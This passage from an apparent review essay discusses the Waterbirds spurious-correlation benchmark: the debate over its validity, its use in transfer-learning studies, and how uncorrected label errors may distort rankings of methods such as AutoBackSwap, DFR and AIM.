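They also found that networks had learned to use a cue nobody had planted, a Chinese watermark that appears in many ImageNet pictures of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation picture lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A method designed to handle a known background would not have prevented this. The AutoBackSwap paper acknowledges this limitation in its own method and warns against assuming that a network that ignores backgrounds is robust in other ways.

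The objection is to the number of cues, not to how Waterbirds was made. UrbanCars was built the same way, with cut-out objects, scenes from Places, a 95% correlation, and balanced validation and test sets.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) is less clearly critical of Waterbirds than its title suggests. Its researchers expected Citybirds, their copy with urban and rural scenes, to be as valid as Waterbirds, so they probably did not consider the original worthless.

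Researchers who defend the dataset value its controlled construction, which Alshami and colleagues say lets researchers study how models handle spurious correlations. Alshami and colleagues did this themselves by comparing the 95% and 100% versions. The experiment without minority groups in *Automated Background Swapping* was also easy to set up, because every picture already had a background label. With ordinary photographs, someone would first have had to label thousands of backgrounds.

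Statisticians have a related use for it. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, study how to adapt a classifier from one population to another when the groups occur in different proportions. They assume that

$$P_{\text{source}}(X_2 \mid Y, X_1) = P_{\text{target}}(X_2 \mid Y, X_1)$$

where *Y* is the label, $X_1$ is the group feature and $X_2$ is everything else. If $X_1$ is the background, this means that waterbirds on land look the same in both populations and only their number changes. In most real data this is a guess. In Waterbirds it should be nearly true, because the makers used the same sources and the same pasting procedure for every split and changed only how often each type of bird got each background. Cheng and colleagues use the dataset as a partly artificial test of their method, alongside simulations.

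The two sides are mostly addressing different claims. A dataset with one known cue is useful for an experiment on that cue, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a method makes classifiers robust in general. Li and colleagues give strong evidence for the second point, and none of the defenders' examples contradicts it.

### Whether recent papers deal with the known faults

*MaskTune* reported the wrong labels and the extra birds in 2022, but recent papers have largely ignored the corrections. *Automated Background Swapping* mentions neither fault and gives the original group sizes for its training data. Alshami and colleagues cite *MaskTune* for its masking method but take their data from the original release and the 100% version. Alavi's 2026 paper is an exception, since it identifies the text search that put meadowlarks among the waterbirds.

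Researchers understandably keep the original data because scores on the corrected copy are not comparable with scores published on the original, and rerunning every earlier method takes a lot of work. But testing the same networks with both sets of labels would keep the comparison and take almost no extra work.

The faults also affect methods differently. AutoBackSwap pastes scenes with stray gulls behind both landbirds and waterbirds, so a gull in the distance no longer predicts the label. But it also pastes each mislabelled meadowlark onto both kinds of background, always with the label "waterbird". This trains the network to classify meadowlarks as waterbirds on any background, which matches their labels in the test set.

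Such effects matter most at the top of the ranking, where AIM with ConvNeXt-tiny scored 92.7%, DFR 92.9% and AutoBackSwap 93.0%. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score about 93% on waterbirds on land. All three scores are close to that, and corrected labels could easily change their order.
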